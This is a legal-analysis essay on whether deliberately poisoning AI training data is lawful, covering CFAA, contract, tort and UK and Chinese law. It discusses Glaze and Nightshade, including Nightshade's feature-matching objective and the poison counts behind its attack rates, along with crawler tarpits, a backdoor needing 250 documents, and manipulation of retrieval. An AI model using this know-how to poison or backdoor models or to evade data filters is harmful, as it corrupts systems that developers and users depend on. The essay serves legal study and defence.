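# The Legal Status of Deliberately Poisoning AI Training Data

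## What data poisoning is and which laws could reach it

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or planting data so that an AI model trained on it behaves worse or differently. Computer-security researchers have long studied it, mostly as a contest between one attacker and one defender, but the people who now do it have little in common. Some artists alter their pictures so that image generators learn the wrong things. Some website owners feed nonsense to the programs that copy their pages. Activists try to damage AI models on principle, marketers plant false claims about products, and a saboteur might want a model that drops its safeguards when given a secret cue.

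No known statute makes data poisoning an offence by name. Its legality depends on laws made for other purposes, such as those on hacking, breach of contract, damage to property and false advertising. These laws can treat two technically identical acts very differently because much in them depends on permission, which in turn depends on how the data reached the model.

### From web page to model

Suppose a heating engineer publishes a page on how to relight a boiler. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, finds the page through a link and saves it for an AI developer. The engineer may have posted a robots.txt file listing pages that crawlers may not visit, but the file is only a notice, and a crawler can ignore it. The copy joins a very large collection, from which filtering software removes menus, adverts, duplicates and pages that look like spam. Staff or other programs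 may then label what remains or give some sources more weight.

During training, the model predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it, and software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. The boiler page slightly changes those numbers but usually leaves no copy that anyone could find and delete. The developer then trains the model further on narrower material, including safety training data, which consists of examples and human ratings that teach the model to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. After release, the developer may also train the next version on users' reactions.

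False data can get in at almost any point in this pipeline. The engineer can write a wrong instruction, or set up the site to send crawlers a different page from the one human visitors see. An employee of the developer can change the saved copy or its label. Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a UK law firm's guide for companies that buy AI systems, lists five entry points: datasets from vendors, scraped web pages, a company's own files, employee feedback, and model updates that bring in new sources. The firm also warns that repairing the damage often requires retraining the model, whereas an ordinary software fault would need only a patch. Retraining would probably be the largest cost the developer claimed in a lawsuit.

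One false boiler page will probably have no effect, since filters may drop it and correct pages on the same subject will outweigh it. But a poisoner may not need much false data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which poisoning less than 1% of a training set meaningfully changed how a classifier performed. Anthropic later needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger.

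### Four routes into the training data

In the boiler page example, the developer takes data that nobody offered. The engineer signed no agreement and may have asked crawlers to stay away. If the page is false, the developer has to explain why anyone owes a duty of accuracy to someone who copies their work uninvited. Artists who alter their own pictures and website operators who set traps for crawlers are in the same position as the engineer.

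The legal position changes when a person hands data over under an agreement. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a listener who dislikes pop and leaves a pop playlist running in an empty room so that the music service will recommend pop to others who dislike it. The listener has accepted the service's terms, which may forbid this. A freelance data labeler has promised more and been paid for it.

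A poisoner can also plant data in a collection that many developers share, without dealing with any of them. Some very large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. When an address lapses, someone else can buy it and put new content there, which everyone who uses the list afterwards will collect. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, credits the security researcher Will Pearce with drawing attention to this kind of weakness in a 2023 conference talk. These cases are legally difficult because the buyer owns the address and can ordinarily publish there at will, so any wrong has to lie in exploiting other people's reliance on the list.

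Finally, an insider can write false data directly into the training pipeline. The developer gave the insider permission to use the system, so the dispute is about how far that permission went. *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for forensic investigation of AI systems, assigns poisoning to the data-preparation stage when someone alters a dataset after the developer has acquired it. Investigators would then focus on how the data changed. A developer that keeps good records can compare versions of the dataset and see who edited what, but it has no such record for the web at large.

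The law is easier to apply to an outsider who breaks in to reach the same files, because the break-in is an offence whatever the intruder does next. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) discusses an attacker who intercepts a model during download and alters it, and treats this as a fairly straightforward violation of US hacking law.

### Training and retrieval

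Press reports often use "poisoning" to mean misleading a chatbot's retrieval (the web pages it looks up while it answers) rather than corrupting its training data. In the best-known example of 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a joke article on his personal website that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating his claims, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced Germain's account under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* and wrote that all it takes is to create a website.

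The details of the stunt point to retrieval. A day is too short for a developer to collect a page, train a large model on it and release the result. Germain also found that some chatbots flagged the article as a possible joke, so he added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. That edit could immediately affect a system that looks up the page, but not a model that had already been trained. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* described the method as a modern version of search-engine optimisation, the craft of getting a page to rank highly in search results. The stunt worked partly because hardly anyone else had written on the subject.

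Chinese sources vary in how strictly they separate poisoned training data from false material retrieved for an answer. The Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) investigation *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), which covers companies that sell influence over chatbots' answers, quotes Lian Yunbo, who runs an AI centre at a Chinese research academy. He wants people to establish first whether the problem arose during training or while the model was retrieving material for an answer. China's Ministry of State Security is less strict. Its notice, carried in April 2026 by 环球网's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, defined data poisoning as an attack on training data but then described false web content as entering through both training and retrieval.

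The same page can mislead retrieval and corrupt training, since a crawler may collect Germain's article for a future training set. But the two effects make for different lawsuits. Misleading retrieval leaves the model unchanged, and correcting or removing the page will often end the problem. That is hard to call damage to a computer, and much easier to call false advertising if the page was selling something. Corrupting training, however, may leave a lasting fault in a product that cost a great deal to build.

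### The bodies of law

Computer-misuse statutes come closest to a law against poisoning. The main American one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law that, among other things, forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or information without authorization. Prosecutors can seek prison terms and fines, and a victim with sufficient losses can sue for compensation and a court order to stop the conduct. Siva Kumar and colleagues applied the statute to an experiment in which researchers poisoned a healthcare dataset, changing the drug doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%. They found a violation plausible because prosecutors could argue that the poisoned examples were "code" and damaged the model. They were less sure about a system such as Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from whatever the public typed to it. If a system is built to learn from any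 input, it is unclear when an input becomes malicious or when the system counts as damaged.

Generally, only the other party to a contract can sue for its breach. That party can recover the money it would have had if the poisoner had kept the promise, and it can often end the relationship. A developer cannot enforce terms against someone who never accepted them. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that some courts had also treated a breach of a website's terms as a violation of the CFAA, which could have led to prosecution. The Supreme Court weakened that theory considerably in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so their 2018 analysis now overstates the legal effect of terms of service.

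Tort law deals with wrongs between people who may have no agreement with each other. The injured party can sue for compensation and sometimes win punitive damages or an injunction, a court order to stop. Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone else's movable property, has become the usual claim for unwanted interference with computers. Negligence is available in principle against a person who was careless. But poisoning wastes a developer's computing time and staff hours and makes its product worse without breaking any machine, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence.

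Fraud requires a lie told to obtain money or property. In the United States, federal prosecutors can charge wire fraud when the scheme uses electronic communications, and Siva Kumar and colleagues expected them to add it to a hacking charge. A deceived person can also sue for the resulting loss. Fraud law fits a paid worker who bills for false labels far better than an artist who only wants the developer to leave them alone. Unfair-competition law is broader because it covers misleading commercial claims even if nobody handed over money. Competitors can sue for damages and an order to stop, and regulators can impose fines. 陈 and 朱 (2026), two scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that under Chinese law a company can be liable for invented rankings or expert reviews even if nobody proves that an AI cited them or that a consumer believed them.

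Under product liability law, a person harmed by a product normally sues the company that made or sold it, rather than whoever poisoned the data. The claimant seeks compensation for injury or property damage and in many cases must show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Siva Kumar and colleagues observed that courts had generally not held software vendors liable for attacks by outsiders. They also saw no industry standard against which a court could measure a developer's precautions. A single product may also combine an academic model, open-source software and a commercial cloud service, which makes it hard to tell whose component failed.

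### No ruling on poisoned training data

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether poisoning training data is unlawful. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that judges had had little reason to apply existing law to attacks on machine learning. In 2021, Vincent and colleagues predicted that the legality of poisoning was "likely to remain an open question". The lack of rulings doesn't show that poisoning is lawful. To bring a case, a developer has to notice the poisoned data, identify who did it and probably disclose a good deal about its training data.

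Courts have decided related cases. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld a copyright ruling for Thomson Reuters against a former rival in legal research, in a dispute over taking data for AI training (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). In June, a Munich court held that Google can be directly liable for false statements in its AI answers. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judges treated an AI summary as Google's own content, not as a list of search results.

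A Chinese case comes closer to data poisoning. According to 荔枝新闻's *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000* (2026), a software company used AI to mass-produce fake reviews that were built around a competitor's product name and linked to its own product. The court found unfair competition and awarded 3,000 yuan, a few hundred dollars. But the company wanted search-engine traffic, and nobody had to show that a model had learned from the reviews.

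### Three questions for every case

There is no precedent, so a court's treatment of a given act of poisoning would probably depend on how the data entered the training set, what the person intended, and what harm the other side can prove.

Whether someone had permission for what they did depends largely on how the data got into the training set. A false sentence could have the same effect on a model whether it was posted on the engineer's own website, submitted in a paid labelling job or typed into a developer's files by an employee. The website owner may have broken no promise and entered no one's system. The labeller has probably broken a contract, and the employee may also face a hacking charge.

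Intent matters because the CFAA's damage offence and fraud both require it, and because a good motive may affect how a prosecutor or jury sees the case. Vincent and colleagues think whether people regard poisoning as political dissent or sabotage will depend on the society and the specifics. A court could rarely tell the purpose from the technique alone. An altered picture may be meant to protect one artist's style or to spoil an image generator for everybody, so the court would have to look at what the person wrote, whom they recruited and how widely they spread the files.

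Harm is likely to be the hardest to prove. Vincent and colleagues point out that if the developer finds and deletes the poison, the poisoner has in effect only withheld data, and the developer's loss shrinks to the cost of finding and removing it. If the developer misses the poison, it must trace a fault in the model to particular documents among an enormous number. Chatbot answers also vary, which makes harm harder to prove. Lian told the 北京青年报 reporters that an answer may be skewed today and normal tomorrow. 陈 and 朱 would therefore not let a court infer an effect from a single answer. They suggest repeated tests over time and records of what the defendant published and when. Even then, they say, a wrong answer would not by itself establish that someone had disrupted the AI service in the legal sense.

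## Artists who cloak their images: Glaze, Nightshade and the US hacking statute

Artists who alter their own pictures are the most defensive of the people who poison training data. Copyright gives them only partial protection against imitation by AI. When OpenAI added an image feature to ChatGPT in March 2025, users produced many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company, and legal experts pointed out that copyright protects a particular drawing but not an artist's style. By June 2025, people had downloaded two protective tools, Glaze and Nightshade, more than 8.8 million times, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

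Glaze and Nightshade come from the same team at the University of Chicago. Each adds a cloak to a picture, which people barely notice but which misleads a model trained on it. Glaze masks the artist's style, while Nightshade teaches the model something false. That difference affects how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) might apply.

### How the two cloaks work

A common way to imitate an artist is to download an open image model and train it a little further on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures. Glaze is meant to disrupt this by finding small changes that leave a picture looking the same to people but make it appear to a model "like a dramatically different art style", in the makers' words, quoted in Fordham IPLJ's *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*. An imitator who trains on watercolours cloaked this way might end up with a model that paints in thick oils. Glaze works only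 if most of the imitator's training pictures are cloaked, and it affects only the imitator's own copy of the model.

Nightshade targets the model that everyone uses. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that even a huge training set contains few pictures of any one thing. They examined LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned images, and found the word "dragon" in only 0.049% of the captions. More than 92% of the concepts they checked appeared with fewer than 240,000 images. To change what a model draws when a user asks for a dragon, a poisoner therefore has to outweigh only the images of dragons.

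The crude way to do this is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. With 1,000 such pictures the researchers could usually make a model draw cats on request for dogs, but a filter that compared captions with images caught 89% of the fakes. Nightshade hides the mismatch. It takes a real photograph of a dog, x, with an honest caption, and generates a typical picture of a cat, a. It then looks for a small change to the dog's pixels, δ, that minimises the distance

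D(F(x + δ), F(a)), while keeping the size of δ below a limit p.

Here F is the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features, D measures how far apart two of these lists are, and p limits how visible the change can be. A person still sees a dog with a correct caption, but a model that trains on the picture receives the features of a cat with the word "dog".

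Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million images and updated three existing models with 100,000 new images each. Fifty Nightshade pictures aimed at one concept made the models fail on it 70–80% of the time, and 200 pushed the failure rate above 84%. The effect also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also spoiled the output for "puppy" and "husky". The researchers then attacked 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model, using 100 pictures for each concept. The model's output got worse even on untargeted prompts, and by their measures its quality fell below that of an image generator from 2017.

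These training runs were small, which makes the tool look more effective than it would be in larger ones. In the model trained from scratch, a successful attack needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. LAION-Aesthetic has roughly 620,000 pictures related to dragons, so the same ratio would require more than 12,000 poisoned ones. Poisoning an update to an existing model may take far fewer, but a single illustrator is still unlikely to change a large commercial model.

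### LightShed and the current state of the tools

The cloaks have also become much easier to detect. In 2023 the Nightshade team tested several filters against its own tool, and those that looked for mismatched captions or unusually surprising images found less than half of the poisoned pictures. Two years later, in *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the publicly downloadable cloaking tools to make their own cloaked pictures, trained software to recognise the traces, and then used it to remove them. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images, with no false alarms on clean ones, and also worked against Glaze. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having developers train on their work without consent.

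Nightshade's makers expected some detection and were not much troubled by it, because a developer who spots the cloaked pictures and throws them out has done what the artist wanted. LightShed weakens that argument because it lets a developer clean the pictures and train on them, though doing so may raise a separate problem under the laws against circumventing copy protection. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research, but a developer with competent engineers could probably build something similar. The makers of the cloaks could also change them in response. For now, it would be unwise to assume that a cloaked picture will harm a developer who checks for cloaking.

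### What the makers say they want

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as copyright protection. Artists can't reliably check whether developers obeyed their opt-out lists and robots.txt files, and Nightshade is meant to make ignoring them expensive. The researchers hope the risk will persuade developers to negotiate licences for training data, and they suggest that companies such as Disney could use the tool on their characters. They told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publishing it.

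The same paper, however, describes an attack that "seeks to corrupt the base model" for all its users, and measures how many such attacks it takes to disable one. A developer's lawyer would read that passage to a jury, and the artist's lawyer would read the one about licensing. Both passages describe the tool fairly, since it can deter developers only if it can harm their models. The CFAA has an exception for police and intelligence agencies but none for copyright owners protecting their work, so the artist's good motive would help only if it bore on the ordinary elements of the offence.

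### Access offences and the damage offence

Several offences in the CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) depend on access, and these best fit the ordinary idea of hacking. One covers a person who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Two others cover a person who accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage, whether recklessly or not.

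An artist who uploads a picture to a portfolio site hasn't entered a developer's computer. The developer's crawler fetches the picture from the site, and whether it is entitled to do so is a question about the developer's conduct. The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) makes an access charge look even less promising. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database for an acquaintance in return for about $5,000. He broke his department's rules, but his login allowed him to see the record, and the Court reversed his conviction. The test, which the Court described as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", is whether a person can enter a system, or a part of it, even if their purpose is improper.

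The decision left open whether a gate must be technical or can also be a rule in a contract or policy, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* noted. The digital-rights group EFF found the footnote on this point odd, since most of the opinion seemed to require defeating a technical barrier. The question makes little difference to the artist, who has agreed to no policy and gone through neither kind of gate.

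If the CFAA applies to artists who cloak their images, it will be through the damage offence, § 1030(a)(5)(A). It applies to a person who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. The person does not have to access the computer. Congress defined damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of a program, a system, data or information.

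The best decision to test Glaze and Nightshade against is *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union of North America* (2011), from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Pulte, a home builder, fired a construction worker in 2009, which the union said was for wearing a union T-shirt. The union organised thousands of calls and emails to Pulte's sales offices and executives, partly through an automatic dialling service. Customers couldn't get through, and inboxes filled up until employees could no longer reach their business email. A trial judge threw out Pulte's claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Sixth Circuit revived the damage claim. It did not revive the access claim, because the company's phones and inboxes were open to the public. The court decided only that Pulte's allegations, if true, could support a lawsuit, not that the union had broken the law.

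### Does posting a picture transmit it?

The union did not dispute that its calls and emails were transmissions, but an artist would dispute that a cloaked picture is one. The Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction used in western states, requires proof that the defendant knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command "to a computer". The artist sends the picture to a web host, whose computer suffers no harm. The picture reaches the developer only because the developer's own program downloaded it.

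That is a good argument, but the word "causes" keeps it from being decisive. Someone who hides a virus in a file on a website can hardly escape the statute just because the victims chose to download it. Courts have also read "transmission" broadly. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, note that it can include handing over code on a USB stick, and in one case a court applied it to radio signals that jammed an emergency dispatch system. A prosecutor could argue that a cloaked picture is information, that the artist put it where crawlers would find it, and that the crawler's request was just the means of delivery.

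The artist also has to cause the transmission knowingly. Nightshade's makers say that owners don't know which sites developers will scrape, or when, so an artist may have no particular recipient in mind. But someone who uses the tool to affect training can't very plausibly deny expecting a crawler to download the images. A Glaze user who hopes nobody will copy the pictures can deny it more plausibly.

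### Is a poisoned model a damaged computer?

The "protected computer" requirement is little help to the artist. The term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and the Supreme Court has read it to cover, at a minimum, every computer connected to the internet, so a developer's servers qualify. The model is a very large file of numbers that other software runs, so a court could treat it as data or as part of a program stored on those servers.

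It is much harder to say whether worse output counts as damage. The Sixth Circuit used dictionary definitions for the words the statute leaves undefined. "Impairment" meant deterioration or weakening, and "integrity" meant an uncorrupted condition or soundness. The court concluded that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound system or reduces someone's ability to use it. On that reading, a developer could offer as evidence of damage an image model that used to draw dogs and now draws cats.

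The argument is strongest if the developer updated an existing model. A model trained from scratch on poisoned images was never sound, so it is difficult to say what deteriorated. The developer could instead argue that the training set was impaired, but adding a misleading image does not alter the others. It could also compare the poisoned model with the better one it would have had without the poisoning. A court might accept that comparison, though it is a stretch to call a model impaired because it turned out worse than its developer hoped.

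Cloaked images also differ from the union's campaign in how they could cause harm. The Sixth Circuit stressed that the volume of the messages had hurt Pulte, not their content. Two hundred pictures will not slow a crawler that collects millions, so any harm comes from their content. The Supreme Court later said that the CFAA's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. The artist would argue that the training software worked as its programmers intended but learned from bad material. The developer would reply that, for its users, a model full of wrong associations is effectively a corrupted file.

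Siva Kumar and colleagues sensibly distinguish between fooling a finished model and poisoning one. A strange input can make a finished model give one wrong answer, but it doesn't change the model, so they see no damage. Poisoning does change the model, which exposes Nightshade to a claim of damage, at least when it works. Glaze is much less exposed because it leaves the shared model alone, and an imitator's private copy that fails to learn a watercolour style hasn't lost any ability it had before.

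### Permission and purpose

In the damage offence, "without authorization" describes the damage. The developer therefore doesn't need to show that it barred the artist from its computers, and the artist can't win just by pointing out that the crawler accepted any picture on the web. Pulte's claim survived even though it had allowed the public to call and email.

Still, the union aimed its messages at Pulte, while the artist sent nothing specifically to the developer. A developer that copies pictures without asking has arguably accepted them as they are, including any changes their owners made, and artists don't need a developer's permission to edit their own drawings. The developer's best answer is that it agreed to collect ordinary pictures and could not see that these were different. An artist could weaken that answer by posting a clear notice that the images carry Nightshade and are not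 for training. But the notice might also help prove the artist's intent, because it shows that they knew what the cloak was for.

The Sixth Circuit held that a defendant acts intentionally when causing damage is their "conscious purpose", even if they don't know exactly what will happen. It found that the complaint suggested such a purpose, because the union had picked out three executives, used an automatic dialler and urged members to "fight back". In an artist's case, a prosecutor would look in posts and messages for remarks like "let's break their model", which suggests an intent to damage in a way that "I don't want my style copied" does not.

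Many Nightshade users probably have a purpose in between. They would prefer that no developer train on their pictures, and they want to damage the model only if one does. A court could treat this as a threat the artist hoped never to carry out, or as an intent to damage the model of any developer who ignores the threat. The second reading seems more natural to me for Nightshade, because the tool does nothing useful for the artist against a developer who doesn't fear damage.

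That reading may still be hard to apply to an artist with twenty pictures, who can hardly expect to damage a commercial model. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so a failed attack could still be a crime, but only if the artist had the same intent.

### What legal scholars have concluded

The writers most willing to apply the CFAA to poisoning were considering a different kind of poisoner from an artist who cloaks images. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues thought a violation plausible. In 2020 a partly different team with the same lead author called poisoning a *prima facie* violation of the damage offence, meaning that the facts appeared to satisfy it unless the defendant had an answer. That analysis assumed that the poisoner was a registered user of a paid AI service who fed bad data into a live system, and its main example was Microsoft's Tay chatbot. Such a user clearly transmits something,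 and the system is already working when the bad data arrives. Neither point is clear when a crawler copies a picture from an artist's website. The analysis also barely addresses whether a poisoner lacks authorization, and that issue may offer the artist's best defence.

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, were more doubtful. They imagined a lender that asks internet users to rate behaviour as risky or cautious and trains a credit-scoring model on the answers. A group of teenagers submits thousands of skateboarding pictures, all rated cautious. One of the teenagers, whose social-media page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers could be planting a hidden flaw in the lender's system or "just playing by the rules" of a badly designed one.

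Calo and colleagues drew on *United States v. Kane* for the second view. In that case, a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the CFAA because he had not bypassed any security. The ruling is unpublished and has little weight as precedent, but it helps the artist, who has even less contact with the developer's system than the gambler had with the machine.

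Calo and colleagues also worried that a broad reading of the CFAA would cover too much. If defacing a stop sign to fool a driverless car is hacking, they asked, is wearing make-up that defeats facial recognition hacking too? The two acts look much the same under the Act, even though people have a right to paint their own faces but not stop signs. Cloaking a drawing is closer to wearing the make-up. Calo and colleagues also noted that courts tend to read the Act more broadly when public safety is at stake, which is not the case when an image generator draws dogs badly.

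Even after *Van Buren*, Kilovaty (2024) contends in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that someone who words a prompt to get around a chatbot's content restrictions has gone through a closed gate, like a hacker who exploits a flaw in a database. A developer might try to extend this argument to Nightshade, whose makers designed it to get past filters. But Kilovaty acknowledges that it is hard to decide whether such restrictions are a real barrier or only a "speed bump", a distinction he takes from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The access offence he discusses also requires the defendant to obtain information, and the artist obtains none.

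Prosecutors could therefore charge an artist, but their case would be weak on several elements of the offense. The artist most at risk would be one who used Nightshade, openly said the aim was to break a model, and damaged one that had previously worked. An ordinary Glaze user faces little risk under this statute.

### Two hundred pictures and a $40,000 bill

Suppose an artist posts 200 pictures cloaked with Nightshade, a developer's crawler copies them, and the developer spends $40,000 on filtering. To bring a civil claim under the US hacking statute, the developer must show one of five listed kinds of harm. Only one fits these facts, a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The other four concern medical care, physical injury, public health or safety, and certain government computers. The $40,000 exceeds the minimum, but the developer must still show that the spending counts as loss and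 that this artist's violation caused it.

The Act defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding to an offence, assessing damage, and restoring data or a system. Lost revenue counts if it results from an interruption of service. If a poisoned model keeps producing pictures, there is no interruption, so the developer probably couldn't count sales it lost because the pictures were bad.

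If the developer filtered the pictures out before training, its claim looks weak. No model has changed, and without damage there is no completed damage offence to respond to. The money spent on filtering is closer to the ordinary cost of cleaning web data. The developer could argue that the artist attempted the offence and that filtering was a reasonable response, but it would then have to prove the artist's intention without any damage as evidence. The Supreme Court's remark that "loss" relates to costs caused by harm to data, programs or systems makes that argument even harder.

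The filter's cost may not all be attributable to this artist. If the filter screened the whole collection and the court divided the cost equally among the cloaked pictures it found, the share for this artist's 200 pictures would reach $5,000 only if the filter found no more than 1,600 in total. If it found 10,000, the share would be $800. The developer would have a stronger case with invoices showing that staff spent the money investigating these 200 files in particular.

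Now suppose the filter missed the pictures, an update spoiled a working model, and engineers spent the $40,000 finding the cause, removing the files and restoring the model. These costs closely match the statute's examples of loss and are well above the $5,000 threshold. If the developer could prove the other elements, it could recover its economic losses and ask for an injunction, provided it sued within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. In a criminal case, passing the same threshold would raise the maximum prison sentence for a first offence from one year to ten.

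Good filtering makes that second situation unlikely. A filter that matched LightShed's detection rate would miss, on average, one picture for every 25 artists who did the same thing with 200 pictures each. A developer with a much worse filter might suffer real damage, but would still have to trace it to this artist's 200 pictures.

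## Websites that feed false pages to AI crawlers

A website's server answers each request separately, so it can send an AI crawler a page that no human visitor sees, whereas an artist who posts a cloaked picture shows everyone the same file. Website operators have started doing this mostly because crawlers ignore robots.txt or get around it. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that OpenAI's crawler hit one deliberately pointless website more than three million times in a day, and that Anthropic's hit the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day.

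It is easier to argue that a website operator "transmitted" something to the developer than that an artist did, because the operator's own server sends the false page directly to the crawler. But the crawler requested the page, sometimes after the operator had prohibited crawling, so most of the legal argument is about consent.

### Mazes, decoys and false charts

Nepenthes, free software by a pseudonymous programmer called Aaron B, is a tarpit, a program that keeps a crawler busy with an endless supply of pages. A simple crawler downloads a page and follows its links, and every Nepenthes page contains dozens of links to more Nepenthes pages. According to OSnews' *Nepenthes*, the software generates these pages at random but makes them look like ordinary files that never change. It also responds slowly on purpose, to waste the crawler's time and keep the crawler from overloading the website.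 The operator can add babble, which is text generated by choosing each word based on which words tend to follow the previous one.

Nepenthes mainly wastes a crawler's time, but with the babble turned on it could also poison a model. Aaron B suggests using the maze defensively, to make a crawler unlikely to find the real pages, or offensively, so that AI companies take in as much rubbish as they can store and "choke on it". A later tarpit, Iocaine, is aimed more at poisoning. Its author, Nagy, told Ars Technica that it immediately got rid of about 94% of the bot traffic to his site (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*). That is good evidence that a tarpit can protect a server, but there is much less evidence that one can harm a model. Aaron B's logs record millions of crawler visits, but not whether any of the babble got past a developer's filters.

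Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers its customers a milder version called AI Labyrinth. When the software suspects that a visitor is an unauthorised AI crawler, it adds hidden links to decoy pages that an AI model wrote in advance. In *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), Cloudflare says that the decoys contain real scientific facts unrelated to the website, because it does not want to spread misinformation. The company describes removing security flaws from the pages but doesn't mention checking the facts, so the decoys probably contain some errors. Still, a model that trains on them should mostly learn accurate science. AI Labyrinth therefore does more to withhold a site's content than to poison training data. It also helps Cloudflare identify crawlers, since few humans would follow four links through irrelevant text.

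Gamers Nexus, which reviews computer hardware, has instead put false material in pages that people want to read. *Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane*, a user's post on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop, summarizes the reviewers' 2026 video and describes "poisoned" data hidden in hardware charts. Bots that should give a game's frame rate reportedly give cookie recipes. This sounds more like misled retrieval than poisoned training, but the charts could also end up in a training set.

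A crawler that obeys robots.txt will stay out of a maze the file puts off limits, but it can avoid a false chart this way only if the publisher bars it from the whole article. A publisher who wants the article to appear in search results may not want to do that. If the publisher lets the crawler read the page, it could collect the false data without ignoring anyone's wishes.

### Does ignoring robots.txt amount to consent?

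A developer whose crawler requests a page has plainly agreed to receive a page, but it is less clear whether the developer has agreed to receive a harmful one. An operator could argue that a developer whose crawler ignores robots.txt accepts whatever the crawler finds. But the file normally lists only the pages to avoid and doesn't warn that some of them could damage a model. Ignoring a "keep out" sign also isn't the same as agreeing to be injured, and courts have held landowners liable for booby traps that injured trespassers.

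The file weakens any complaint by the developer that it expected honest content. An explicit warning, like an artist's notice about Nightshade, would weaken it further, and the developer could hardly rely on having programmed its crawler to ignore warnings. Few website operators will want to post one, though, because developers could use it to identify and filter out the false pages. Cloudflare designed its decoys to keep crawlers from detecting that they had been caught.

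### The mail-bomber in *DPP v Lennon*

A British case about email is closely related to this question. The insurer Domestic & General dismissed David Lennon, aged 16, after he had worked there for three months. In January 2004 he used a program called Avalanche to send the company emails until somebody stopped it. Most of the emails appeared to come from the company's human resources manager, and its servers received at least half a million. Lennon said he had wanted to cause a "bit of a mess up".

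Prosecutors charged Lennon under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, which at the time covered unauthorised changes to a computer's contents made with intent to impair it. The defence accepted that each email changed the server by adding data to it, but argued that the company had consented to every message because a mail server exists to receive email. The trial judge ruled that there was no case to answer.

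The High Court disagreed in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006) and sent the case back. Mr Justice Jack accepted that a company with a mail server ordinarily consents to receive email, much as a householder consents to strangers walking up the path to the front door. But a householder does not consent to burglars, or to "having his letter box choked with rubbish", and the company did not consent to emails sent to disrupt its system rather than to communicate with it. The judge suggested asking what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked permission to start Avalanche. He also considered the emails together rather than one at a time, because Lennon had launched them all with a single action and had meant to disrupt the company from the beginning.

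Lord Justice Keene agreed but put more weight on quantity. In his view, a company that doesn't block unwanted emails may have consented to them, but not to so many arriving so fast that they are likely to overwhelm the server. Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew* reported that Lennon later pleaded guilty and received a curfew.

Parliament rewrote section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* in Part 5 of the Police and Justice Act 2006, but the test of consent is much the same. A person now commits the offence by doing "any unauthorised act in relation to a computer" while knowing that it is unauthorised, and either intending to cause one of several kinds of harm or being reckless about causing it. An act is unauthorised if the person is not responsible for the computer and has no consent from anyone who is. The maximum sentence is ten years.

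This offence is wider than the damage offence in the US hacking statute, which requires intent. A British operator who only wanted to keep crawlers busy could be guilty through recklessness if they knew the babble might end up in a model. The offence also covers making data less reliable. A prosecutor could cite a 2002 judgment, quoted in *Lennon*, in which a judge said that placing a bogus email among a computer's files made the data there less reliable.

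### Pages that a crawler fetches for itself

The mail server in *Lennon* waited for messages, whereas a crawler requests pages. The judge's comparison to rubbish pushed through a letter box therefore does not fit a website that feeds a crawler false pages, because the developer sent the crawler to collect pages from the site.

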